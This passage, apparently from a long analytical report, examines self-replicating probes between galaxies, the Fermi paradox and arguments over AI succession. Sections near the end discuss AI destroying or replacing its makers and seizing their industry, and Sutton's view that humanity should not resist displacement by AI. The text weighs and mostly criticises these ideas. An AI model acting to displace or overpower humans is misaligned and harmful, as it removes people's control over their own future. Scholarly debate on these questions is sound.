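where *d* is the distance, *A* the area that the probe presents to the dust and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains in a given volume. The product *dAρ* is the average number of fatal hits on the way. For an area of one square centimetre and the longest journey at 99 per cent of light speed, it comes to about 3.4, so *R* is about 30, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40. (Their text gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but the result only works with gigaparsecs, a thousand times more, as in their table of distances.)

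The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the probe's area, so even a small increase in area makes a large difference. Without a shield or sturdier construction, a probe with an area of ten square centimetres would suffer an average of 34 fatal hits, and about 10¹⁵ probes would be needed for each galaxy (arithmetic). That is too many even for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm.

Slower probes face fewer dangerous grains, and Armstrong and Sandberg send only two to each galaxy. But they assume the same cross-section of one square centimetre for probes that weigh 15 or 35 tons, and say the probe need only fold up this tightly while it coasts. Thirty-five tons of solid uranium with that cross-section would be a wire about 18 kilometres long. A rod of 100 square centimetres, about 11 centimetres across, would still be about 180 metres long, and by their formula it would need about 130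 launches per galaxy (arithmetic). Two launches looks too few, though 130 may be too pessimistic because a heavy rod could probably survive harder blows than a small probe.

Nobody has counted such grains between the galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg extrapolated from an estimate for grains of a micron or more, and thought the result was too high because most models contain few larger grains. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design, and write that ten times as much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. But by their own formula, 40 probes per target would still reach about 1.3 billion light-years with that much dust, which is a tenth as far as before but well outside the Local Group. The volume within reach would shrink to a thousandth of what it was.

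### Fuel and electronics that last

The probe's mass also depends exponentially on the rocket's efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket extracts 90 per cent of the energy available from fission, but they put current reactor designs at a little over half. If the rocket extracted only half, the probe that slows from 50 per cent of light speed to a stop would weigh about 3,500 tons rather than 31. The launches would then need about two days of power, which the swarm could supply, but the dust problem would be far worse.

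Their fuel masses also don't account for radioactive decay. The fission rocket burns uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years. A flight of two billion light-years at half the speed of light takes at least four billion years, so more than 95 per cent of the fuel would decay before the probe needed it. The fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of about twelve years. The rocket could instead burn deuterium with helium-3, since both are stable and the reaction releases about the same energy per kilogram. A fission probe could carry a longer-lived isotope and convert it into fuel near the end of the flight, but it would need more machinery that still works after billions of years.

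Antimatter does not decay, but it must never touch the walls of its container during the whole voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that making it wastes no more energy than launching the probe. If making it were only one per cent efficient, the antimatter launches would take about 18 hours of power instead of 2.3 (this report's arithmetic), so the energy needed to make antimatter is a lesser worry than storing it.

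The replicator also has to survive the voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if its contents can stay inert on the way to another star, they can stay inert on the way to another galaxy. But they also rely on the replicator to repair damage in flight, which it cannot do while inert. Radiation will slowly corrupt whatever the probe stores, including the instructions for building copies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, lists resistance to damage, self-repair and spare probes as ways to survive long voyages. Engineers cannot test any of these for as long as the voyage would take, so they would have to rely on models of ageing or on how the first probes fared on shorter trips.

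### A heavier probe

A heavier, more active design would answer several of these objections. The probe would be long and narrow, with a one-ton payload behind 10 to 50 tons of shielding. Sensors would detect grains ahead, a laser would strip electrons from them, and a magnetic field would push the charged fragments aside. The shielding would absorb whatever got through. The probe would also carry raw material and tools to make its own spare parts, and slowly decaying isotopes would supply a small amount of power.

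Such a probe could steer, and would probably need to. Its launchers would see a distant galaxy as it was billions of years ago, and the probe would arrive billions of years from now. Galaxies drift at a few hundred kilometres a second relative to the general expansion. Over ten billion years, that drift adds up to about ten million light-years, a hundred times the width of the Milky Way, so a probe on a fixed course could miss. Small early corrections would be enough if the probe's sensors were still working.

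The probe would brake with a magnetic sail, a wide magnetic field that pushes against the thin gas around the target galaxy. The sail needs no propellant and works best at high speed, so the probe would need a rocket only for the last part of the braking. Armstrong and Sandberg knew of the idea but left it out to keep their assumptions conservative. The sail would remove the hardest part of braking by rocket, if its superconducting coil could still work after the voyage.

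All this equipment can fail, so prudent builders might send 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy. Launching a trillion 50-ton probes at 90 per cent of light speed would take about three years of the Dyson swarm's energy output at Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies (arithmetic). That is about 4,000 times the six hours of output that their fusion probes need with a 30-gram replicator, but the swarm's owner could still supply it. Energy is therefore the smallest obstacle. It is harder to build a machine that maintains itself for billions of years. Such a machine has a small-scale version of the closure problem, because its repair tools must be able to repair one another.

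### Why expansion punishes slow probes

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing launched today, even at the speed of light, can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light-years, measured in present-day distances, and calls the region inside it the affectable universe. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can see. Some of them are already receding from us faster than light, but a light signal sent today can still reach them because the expansion of the space it has crossed carries it along.

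Ord's count is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because he includes fainter galaxies. They counted only bright ones, starting from the 170 billion that *A Map of the Universe* gives for the whole observable universe.

Probes that always travel at half of light speed get half as far as light does, and they reach an eighth as many galaxies because volume grows as the cube of distance. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) uses this rule, setting the limit at 16.6 billion light-years multiplied by the probes' speed as a fraction of light speed. The rule fits the paper's scenario because every settled galaxy launches new probes at full speed to its neighbours, so the edge of the settled region advances at a steady average pace.

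A probe that coasts all the way does worse, because it slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Each time distances in the universe double, the probe's momentum halves. A probe launched at 50 per cent of light speed is down to 28 per cent after one doubling, while one launched at 99 per cent is still at 96. Near light speed, a probe can lose half of its momentum and hardly any of its speed. The penalty therefore falls mainly on slow probes, as these shares of the galaxies within light's reach show (arithmetic, using Armstrong and Sandberg's values for the expansion):

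| Launch speed | Steady speed (cube rule) | Coasting after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 51% | 12% |
| 90% | 73% | 24% |
| 99% | 97% | 64% |

This weakens the case for direct flight. At half of light speed, probes that stop and launch again could reach about seven times as many galaxies as probes that coast, provided that the stops are short and the route is fairly straight. A hop of ten million light-years at that speed takes 20 million years, so stopping for a million years to build new launchers would add only 5 per cent. Short hops also avoid most of the trouble with dust, decaying fuel and ageing electronics. Direct flight makes most sense for lightweight probes travelling close to light speed, which need the most speculative brakes. Slower, more plausible craft would do better to hop, but their builders would have to rely on many more generations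 of copies.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The limit of the reachable region moves inward by about one light-year a year. Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the reachable volume. A delay of a million years would put 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, 100 million years 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group's 55 galaxies would still be reachable. The percentages are almost the same for slower craft, down to about 2 per cent of light speed.

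All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that measurements agree with this assumption to within about 10 per cent, and that moderate departures from it would still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit. If dark energy grew stronger over time, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies apart and leave much less time to travel.

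The lost galaxies count as a loss only if it would be good to settle them, and even someone who thinks so has little reason to hurry. Waiting ten million years puts 0.2 per cent of the galaxies out of reach. If engineers used that time to raise the speed of a coasting probe from 80 to 90 per cent of light speed, they would double the number of galaxies it could reach.

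## If expansion is feasible, why do we see no one else's machines?

Even slow probes could cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age. If another civilisation had launched self-copying probes long ago, the probes should have reached the Solar System by now, but nobody has found one. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, 2018).

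### The Hart–Tipler argument

Hart began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. Possible explanations are that travel between stars is impossible, that others chose not to come, that they have not had time, or that they came and left. Hart thought most such explanations fail because they have to cover every civilisation at every stage of its history. If the inhabitants of a planet circling Vega preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, their descendants might feel differently a thousand years later, and so might the inhabitants of Sirius.

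Hart wrote about colonists, but the physicist Frank Tipler replaced them with self-copying machines in his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". Ornstein noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) that such machines avoided the cost and fragility of human-like travellers. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Tipler claimed that the machines could explore the Galaxy in less than 300 million years using the rockets of his day, and that the initial investment would be less than the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years.

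The combined argument rests on five statements:

1. Other technological civilisations arose in the Galaxy long before ours.
2. At least one of them was able and willing to launch self-copying probes.
3. Those probes would have reached every part of the Galaxy by now.
4. We would notice them if they were in the Solar System.
5. We have noticed none.

These claims cannot all be true. Hart and Tipler rejected the first one and concluded that nobody else is there, or at least that we are very probably the first.

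Machines could more plausibly spread everywhere than colonists could, but we would be less certain to notice them. Rees often says that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Tipler answers in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that "they aren't here" is a plain fact we have to explain. His answer is good for colonists, or for factories that had used up the asteroid belt, but poor for a dead ten-kilogram probe, which could lie unseen on an asteroid indefinitely.

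### Would every civilisation hold back?

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that no sensible civilisation would build such probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that unchecked copying would endanger the builders and anyone the probes met, and that by now the probes would have begun to consume a huge share of the Galaxy's raw materials. They inferred that other civilisations had seen the danger and refrained. They also assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did, so their prediction about raw materials depends partly on that assumption.

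The danger gives a civilisation good reason for caution, since it could hardly recall a probe once it had left. But for caution to explain the silence, every civilisation would have to stop all its own factions from launching probes for as long as it lasted, unless somebody else stopped the probes after launch. David Brin pointed out in 1983 that one exception is enough to fill the Galaxy, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The same objection applies to the idea that civilisations destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues observe that if 99 per cent did so, the survivors would still leave most of the puzzle unsolved.

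### Waves from other galaxies

The exception might also have arisen in another galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how often somebody would have to launch self-copying probes for them to have filled much of the universe by now. His model has only three adjustable parameters:

- the spawn rate *λ*, which is how often an average galaxy launches a wave of probes;
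- the speed *u* at which the wave spreads;
- the start time, before which nobody launches anything.

A galaxy can fill up because a wave starts inside it or because one arrives from elsewhere. The filled fraction *f* is

f = 1 − exp[−(S + W)], with S = λT and W = (4π/3) nλ ∫ r³ dt.

Here *T* is the time since the start, so *S* is the average number of waves that a galaxy would have launched itself. *W* is the average number that would have reached it from outside. To find *W*, Kipping takes each moment since the start, works out the distance *r* that a wave launched then would have covered by now, and counts the launches expected within that distance, where *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The integral adds up these counts. As with dust hits on a probe, exp(−average) is the probability of no arrivals, so one minus this is the share of galaxies that at least one wave has reached.

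Kipping used two start times. The earlier one, 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, allows only for the time a civilisation took to evolve on Earth. The later one, at 7.3 billion years, adds 2.8 billion for rocky planets to form, based on the age of Kepler-444, a star with five of them. The last column below is calculated from his formula.

| Wave speed | Start time after the Big Bang | Launches for a half-full universe | Launches for a 99.9% full universe |
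|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | one per 240,000 galaxies | one per 24,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per million | one per 100,000 |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per billion | one per 100 million |

Such a small number of launches is enough because each early wave grows so large. A wave that left at the earlier start time and travelled at a tenth of light speed would now have a radius of about 1.4 billion light-years and contain some 3.5 million galaxies (arithmetic). Raising the speed tenfold raises the volume a thousandfold. Increasing the filled share of space from half to 99.9 per cent takes only ten times as many launches, so Kipping thinks it unsafe to assume that we happen to live in the empty half.

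Kipping's waves keep a constant speed relative to nearby galaxies, whereas coasting probes slow down. At a tenth of light speed, a coasting probe launched at the earlier start time would have travelled about two-thirds as far as his wave, and a sphere of that radius holds about 30 per cent as many galaxies. Later launches would lose less, so coasting would at most roughly triple the number of launches needed (arithmetic). Whether probes can survive the journey between galaxies matters far more, because if they cannot, the argument applies only to the Milky Way.

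### What our own existence can tell us

Kipping assumes that people like us cannot arise in a galaxy that a wave has filled. If so, our existence may not be evidence that such waves are rare. Suppose an epidemic has emptied some of a country's towns, and a pollster telephones people to ask whether it has emptied theirs. Everyone who answers will say no, whether it has emptied one town in a hundred or 99. Similarly, everyone who wonders about the silence lives in a galaxy no wave has filled.

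Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random pick from all the observers who exist. Under it, our living in an unfilled galaxy tells us almost nothing about how many others are full. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers it implies. There are few observers if launches are extremely rare, because civilisations presumably are too, or if launches are common, because waves soon leave nowhere for observers to arise. Kipping makes the number of observers proportional to *λ* exp(−*kλ*), where *k* collects everything else in the formula, and this is largest when the universe is about 63 per cent full.

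That figure is not a measurement. Under the same rule, a universe that is 10 per cent full still works out at 25 per cent of the maximum weight, and one that is 95 per cent full at 40 per cent. Kipping also accepts that nobody has a definitive theory of this kind of reasoning.

Light from a distant galaxy outruns any wave of machines spreading from it, so we should see a conspicuous wave before it arrives. If the wave started a billion light-years away, and ignoring the expansion of space, we would have nine billion years of warning at a tenth of light speed but only ten million at 99 per cent. The G-HAT survey searched infrared images from the WISE satellite for signs that something had turned a galaxy's starlight into waste heat. It found no obvious cases, as Ivliev reports in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). Observer selection, the fact that we can only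 be observing from a place no wave has overrun, could explain why we see no fast waves, but slow ones would also have to be inconspicuous.

### Very rare, or very recent

The simplest explanation is that nobody else is close enough to have reached us. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this should not surprise us. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how little anyone knows about some of them.

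Sandberg and colleagues show the effect with an invented example. The probability that intelligence arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. With these guesses, the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors can easily be low at once.

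They then drew values at random from published estimates of the real factors. The average result was 53 million civilisations in the Galaxy, yet 30 per cent of the draws gave fewer than one. About 10 per cent gave a number so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. They think even this understates the uncertainty. If life began with the chance assembly of a large molecule, its probability falls exponentially with the molecule's size, which nobody knows. They put the uncertainty in that one factor at 200 orders of magnitude or more.

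This explanation is the strongest available because it needs no assumptions about what aliens want. It also makes Kipping's thresholds less strange. He compares the low spawn rate that our existence seems to require, about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years, to a finely tuned constant of physics, but a product of several small and uncertain probabilities could easily be that low without any tuning. Uncertainty about the rate is not evidence that it is low, however. The published values are guesses, and finding one independent origin of life on a nearby planet would rule out many of the lowest. Being alone in the Galaxy would also not explain why we see no machines if waves of them can arrive from other galaxies.

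Other civilisations may instead exist but have started too recently to reach us. Hart rejected this explanation for the Milky Way. He allowed two million years for crossing the galaxy, which is about 5,000 times older than that, so two civilisations would have to appear almost simultaneously. Much less of a coincidence is needed over larger distances, because a wave of expansion from a billion light-years away takes at least a billion years to arrive, a substantial part of the age of the universe.

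Robin Hanson and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 in their model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand conspicuously and take over the places where others might have arisen. Observers can watch the sky only until such a civilisation reaches them, and if it travels fast, its light arrives only shortly before it does. The model also relies on the physicist Brandon Carter's suggestion that intelligence requires several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes completing them all about 64 times as likely, so most civilisations appear late.

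The model's main weakness is its assumption of hard steps, which Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged in 2025. Kipping considers their challenge strong enough to reduce the model's impact. If the steps were easier, civilisations could have appeared early on many planets, and there would be less reason to expect that expansion began only recently.

### Patchy settlement and weak motives

Civilisations might be common nearby and still leave some stars unsettled. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that settlement spreads as water seeps through porous rock, along some paths and not others. Suppose each settlement has five stars within range but only a 15 per cent chance of ever sending out ships. A settlement that does send ships produces, on average, 0.75 others that do the same, so the expansion dies out. If the chance were somewhat higher, the expansion would continue but leave pockets of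 empty stars behind settlements that stayed put. In 2019, Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues added the motion of the stars and the likelihood that settlers would find some planets unsuitable.

Settlers may stop expanding because they grow comfortable or find no planet they can live on, but these explanations work less well for machines. Kipping points out that habitability would matter much less for a machine, and the same program could run at every stop. Natural hazards could also stop probes. Drake (1985) considered centimetre-sized grains that would destroy ships travelling at a few per cent of light speed, though he noted that meteor studies did not support the idea.

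A lack of motive is harder to dismiss for machines, because their makers choose what they do. In *A Less Terrifying Universe*, Corbet (2025) proposes that the Galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations, very roughly 100,000, and that all of them reach a technological plateau not far above our own. In this account, none builds a Dyson swarm, and all stop exploring out of boredom and fear, because probes bring back less and less that is new but could still turn dangerous. An advantage of this view is that a limit set by physics would apply to every civilisation, whatever its biology or culture.

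But boredom and fear are not limits of that kind. Corbet accepts that near-future technology may be enough to reach the nearest stars, so his plateau explains missing Dyson swarms better than missing probes. He says the assumption that no civilisation wants to send self-copying probes is possibly the weakest link in his argument. His own estimate of the number of civilisations weakens it further. If each of 100,000 civilisations had a one in 10,000 chance of launching such probes, the probability that none did would be about 0.005 per cent (arithmetic). For that probability to reach 50 per cent, each civilisation's chance would have to be below one in 140,000.

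Fear might also lead civilisations to hide from one another. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) suggests they might do so because an enemy could easily destroy ships travelling close to light speed. Hiding explains missing radio signals better than missing probes, since one civilisation's hiding doesn't stop another from launching probes.

### Quiet machines

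Perhaps machines have spread without attracting attention. In a 1983 paper quoted by Centauri Dreams, Freitas argued that our incomplete observations can at most rule out civilisations whose technology is greedy and highly visible. Ivliev has a more detailed proposal. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to one per cent of light speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy that sunlight delivers in nine hours to one square kilometre at the Earth's distance from the Sun (arithmetic). One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for every star within about 100 light-years. If each probe then built two or three more, they could spread through a large region in a few million years without enclosing any stars.

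He also argues that a civilisation able to do this would have good reason to, because distant archives and machines would insure it against disaster at home. In his formula, expansion makes sense if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of such a disaster, *V* the value of surviving it and *c* the cost of the probes. The formula leaves out the harm the probes might do, which was Sagan and Newman's whole objection. Ivliev answers that a careful civilisation would limit the copying and keep the power to shut down each machine, but it is doubtful that it could keep that power over such distances.

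Quiet probes fit what telescopes have found so far, and Ivliev suggests looking for old ones on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. The idea is weak because it requires every expansion to be quiet, since we would notice a single noisy one. Quiet probes will also be hard to tell from no probes at all until somebody searches those places thoroughly. Ivliev himself thinks that no civilisation old and stable enough to send them ever arose within reach of us, so his answer is a version of the rarity explanation, in which lasting industry in space is what is rare.

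### Does AI destroy civilisations first?

The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI might explain why such an industry is rare. According to Ivliev's summary, Garrett thinks AI may develop so quickly that it destroys or destabilises civilisations before they can settle securely on more than one planet.

The suggestion that AI destroys its makers explains the silence only if the machines disappear too. An AI that wiped out its makers and took over their factories would be at least as able to expand as they were, so Hart and Tipler's question would apply to it, and we should ask why we see none of its machines. If many such takeovers had happened nearby, the silence would count against the idea that AI usually replaces its makers and spreads.

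Machines might take over but choose not to expand. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI would see little point in building a galactic empire if the main reasons were prestige or romance. But an AI might also expand to protect itself or gather knowledge, so this explains why we see no machines only if every AI everywhere decided against expanding.

Garrett's idea explains the silence best if AI destroys its makers while it still depends on them. An AI-assisted war could destroy the chip plants and power stations that the machines need, or the machines could wear out with nobody to replace their parts. But almost every civilisation would have to fail in the period between building dangerous AI and building industry that can maintain itself. Nobody knows how long that period lasts, and we have no evidence from other planets. The silence is therefore only weak evidence that AI will destroy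 us. It isn't reassuring either, because the galaxy would be just as silent if AI destroyed its only civilisation.

### What the silence implies for our future

Something must stop most lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread between the stars. Writers call this obstacle the Great Filter. The improbable step may be one we have already taken, such as the origin of life. If it is still ahead, we may fail as others did, although the obstacle need not be fatal. Self-copying machines might be much harder to build than Tipler thought, or every civilisation might decide against building them.

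How much the silence should worry us depends on how likely it was that other civilisations existed. Suppose that before looking at the sky, you gave a 1 per cent chance to some later obstacle that stops practically every civilisation from expanding. Suppose also that without this obstacle, any older civilisation nearby would certainly have reached us. If you thought there was a 30 per cent chance that no such civilisation existed, then by Bayes' rule the silence should raise your estimate for the obstacle to about 3 per cent. If you thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that none existed, the silence should raise your estimate to about 50 per cent.

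Sandberg and colleagues argue that the silence is not a sound reason for pessimism about human survival. The early steps toward intelligent life are so uncertain that such life could be rare, which would make the silence much less surprising. Their conclusion would weaken if astronomers found life that had begun independently on another planet, and weaken further if that life were complex, because fewer of the improbable steps could then be in our past.

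## Would it be good if machines inherited space?

People who expect machines to spread through the Galaxy disagree about whether that would be good. Critics call the view that AI should replace humanity "successionism". *Alignment and Succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits the name to Andrew Critch. Defenders of the view often combine the prediction that AI will replace humanity with the judgement that this would be good, and the two claims need separate arguments.

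### Sutton's prediction

Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is a leading figure in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
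3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton's claim about how intelligence works is the safest, since brains show that matter can be intelligent and he sets no deadline. The claim that researchers won't stop holds only if nobody stops them, so it depends on the lack of a unified authority. Humanity has no such authority, but states that agree on little else have signed treaties restricting particular weapons. Sutton would need to show that they could not restrict superintelligence in the same way.

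Sutton's claim about power fits the history of humans and other animals, but it fits human society less well, because law and inheritance protect many owners who are not especially clever. The same institutions might let people keep control of machines cleverer than themselves, although nobody has tested them against so large a gap in intelligence. Sutton calls all four steps "clear and sure to happen". If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 66 per cent.

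Sutton's conclusion also covers very different futures. He predicts succession to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", which could mean that everyone is dead or that people live on with implants. He accepts that some of these outcomes would be bad. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, agreed with all four steps and still doubted that people should feel comfortable about the result.

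### Sutton's case for welcoming it

In February, Sutton (2026) gave a talk, *The future of AI*, whose abstract describes AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". The conclusion doesn't follow. Ageing is inevitable too, but people reasonably try to delay it and make it less painful. If succession is certain, resisting it altogether may be pointless, but people could still influence when it happens and what the successors are like.

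He gave better reasons in the interview. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building an intelligent machine would be a great success for science. He also divides the history of the universe into stages of dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed things. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they build, so they can improve it more freely.

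Present AI fits this description poorly, because engineers design the training process but cannot explain much of what the trained system does. Self-copying probes also fit it poorly, because they reproduce much as cells do, so a galaxy full of them would extend the age of replication. Nor is a stage better just because it comes later, as the eventual burning out of the stars shows.

Sutton's appeal to kinship is more persuasive. He says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve. Moravec had the same idea when he called future machines "mind children". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a passage in which he described them as "ourselves in more potent form". Good parents don't expect to stay in charge forever, and are glad when their children surpass them. If machines carried on human knowledge and curiosity, their makers might feel the same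 way.

Patel replied that the Nazis were human, and that nobody should be happy to hand power to future Nazis. Kinship therefore does not tell us whether a successor is fit to inherit. Children also resemble their parents through biology and upbringing, while a machine resembles us only as far as its engineers manage to make it.

Sutton answered that the present world is "pretty bad" and that most people have little control over it anyway. He thinks it is aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants. Patel pointed out that Russians who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of revolution they would get. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, without trying to plan their lives.

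Sutton partly agreed, and added that change should be voluntary. This condition would rule out many kinds of succession. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist, but displacing people without their agreement would violate his condition.

### Lives that never happen

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started instead from the number of people who could live in space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling space loses 10³⁸ potential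 lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. If ten billion biological people lived around each star instead, delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of what they offer, whereas extinction before anyone leaves would waste all of it. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. At Ord's rate of loss, about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies in 100 million years, the same reduction would justify an even longer delay. According to a reference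 entry also called *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually apply the phrase to failed or flawed expansion, although Bostrom's title refers to delay.

The argument holds only if the future lives are good. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably make life worth living, but it might not choose to. Among machines that copy themselves, the kinds that copy fastest will become the most common, whether or not they are happy. If they were miserable, a population as large as Bostrom estimates would be a disaster.

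He also assumes that possible people count. A total utilitarian wants to maximize total well-being, and adding a happy person raises the total just as improving someone's life does. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only if it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who is never born is not worse off, so empty galaxies are not a loss to anyone.

Extinction is still terrible on the second view because it kills everyone alive. Bostrom estimated the loss at about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then living, or 240 billion years. He placed this in the same broad range as the harm from poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important without overriding everything else. Living people would have more to lose if some of them could survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the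 chance of that below about 1 per cent. They would then have to weigh faster progress, which might save them from old age, against the risk that it kills everyone.

Someone who rejects the total view should therefore treat expansion as optional, much as most people treat having children. They have a strong reason to oppose any succession that harms living people, and perhaps a reason to want faster medical progress, but no reason to hurry probes to other galaxies. Many people also think it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to fail to create a happy one. For them, settling billions of galaxies risks an enormous wrong, and the happy lives it creates would not be a comparable gain.

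### A universe with nobody in it

Bostrom's larger estimate also requires simulated minds to have experiences. If they have none, his supercluster holds 10²³ biological people at a time, a million billion times fewer. If unconscious machines also replace those people, the number of conscious beings is zero. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with great wealth and advanced technology but nobody left to enjoy it. An astronomer in another galaxy could not distinguish such a society from a thriving one.

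The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks present AI is heading towards something like this. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which depends on our being living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* replies that consciousness may not need autopoiesis, a system's ability to build and maintain itself, and that engineers could build autopoiesis into standard AI systems anyway.

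A space probe that repairs itself, gathers its own energy and builds copies of itself is more lifelike than a chatbot in a data centre. If self-maintenance matters for consciousness, such a probe might be a better candidate than a more intelligent machine that depends on technicians. But Seth's view does not imply that every self-repairing machine is conscious, and a probe might maintain itself by methods quite unlike a cell's.

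Asking machines whether they have experiences will not settle the matter, because a system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that chatbot characters that claim to be conscious can spread by winning people's sympathy, while companies often instruct their systems to deny it. Both pressures affect what machines say about themselves, regardless of whether they have experiences.

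Moravec's gradual brain replacement wouldn't settle whether machines can be conscious either. If each simulated group of neurons sends exactly the same signals as the original, the patient will keep saying that everything feels normal, even if experience has faded. Better evidence could come from studying which brain processes change when people lose and regain consciousness. If a theory of consciousness correctly predicted new cases in people and animals, and its competitors did not, researchers would have some reason to apply it to machines, though they would be less certain about machines very different from any animal.

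Some defenders of succession accept consciousness as a condition. Rees's conversation with the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, takes its title from that idea. But consciousness alone is a weak condition, because a conscious machine could be cruel or spend its existence in pain. Faggella argues for a "worthy successor", which *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes as an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Wright (2026) interviewed him about what makes a successor worthy and which kinds of succession to avoid. His position is stricter than welcoming AI in general, but its merit depends on what "worthy" means and whether anyone could check that a machine met the standard before it took over.

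Kulveit distrusts successionism. He suggests that it appeals to people who build AI because they know the arguments that AI is dangerous but still want to see themselves as good, and believing that replacing humanity is noble removes the conflict. Readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that one could explain any belief in a similar way, including the belief that AI is dangerous. They are right that the origin of a belief does not show that it is false. Kulveit replied that he finds the arguments for successionism weak and that hardly any philosophers endorse it, but this does not answer the arguments either.

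Kulveit makes a stronger point in his appendix. Defenders of succession often argue that some handover might someday be good. That is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that the handover we would get by building AI as fast as possible would be good. He adds that people do not yet understand consciousness or value well enough to make an irreversible choice about them.

Even people who hope for machine successors have reason to study consciousness first, because a delay of a thousand years would put hardly any galaxies out of reach. The risk that humanity destroys itself during the wait matters much more. If that risk were one in 10,000 each year, it would add up to nearly 10 per cent over the thousand years. The case for waiting therefore depends on keeping the world safe in the meantime.

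### Deudney's case for staying home

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks expansion into space would make the world less safe. In *Dark skies* (2020), he argues that space technology has already made nuclear war more likely, because long-range missiles cross space on the way to their targets. A Boston Review article quoted in *Is space colonization desirable?* sums up his view that unfettered expansion would probably increase "the threat of large-scale violence".

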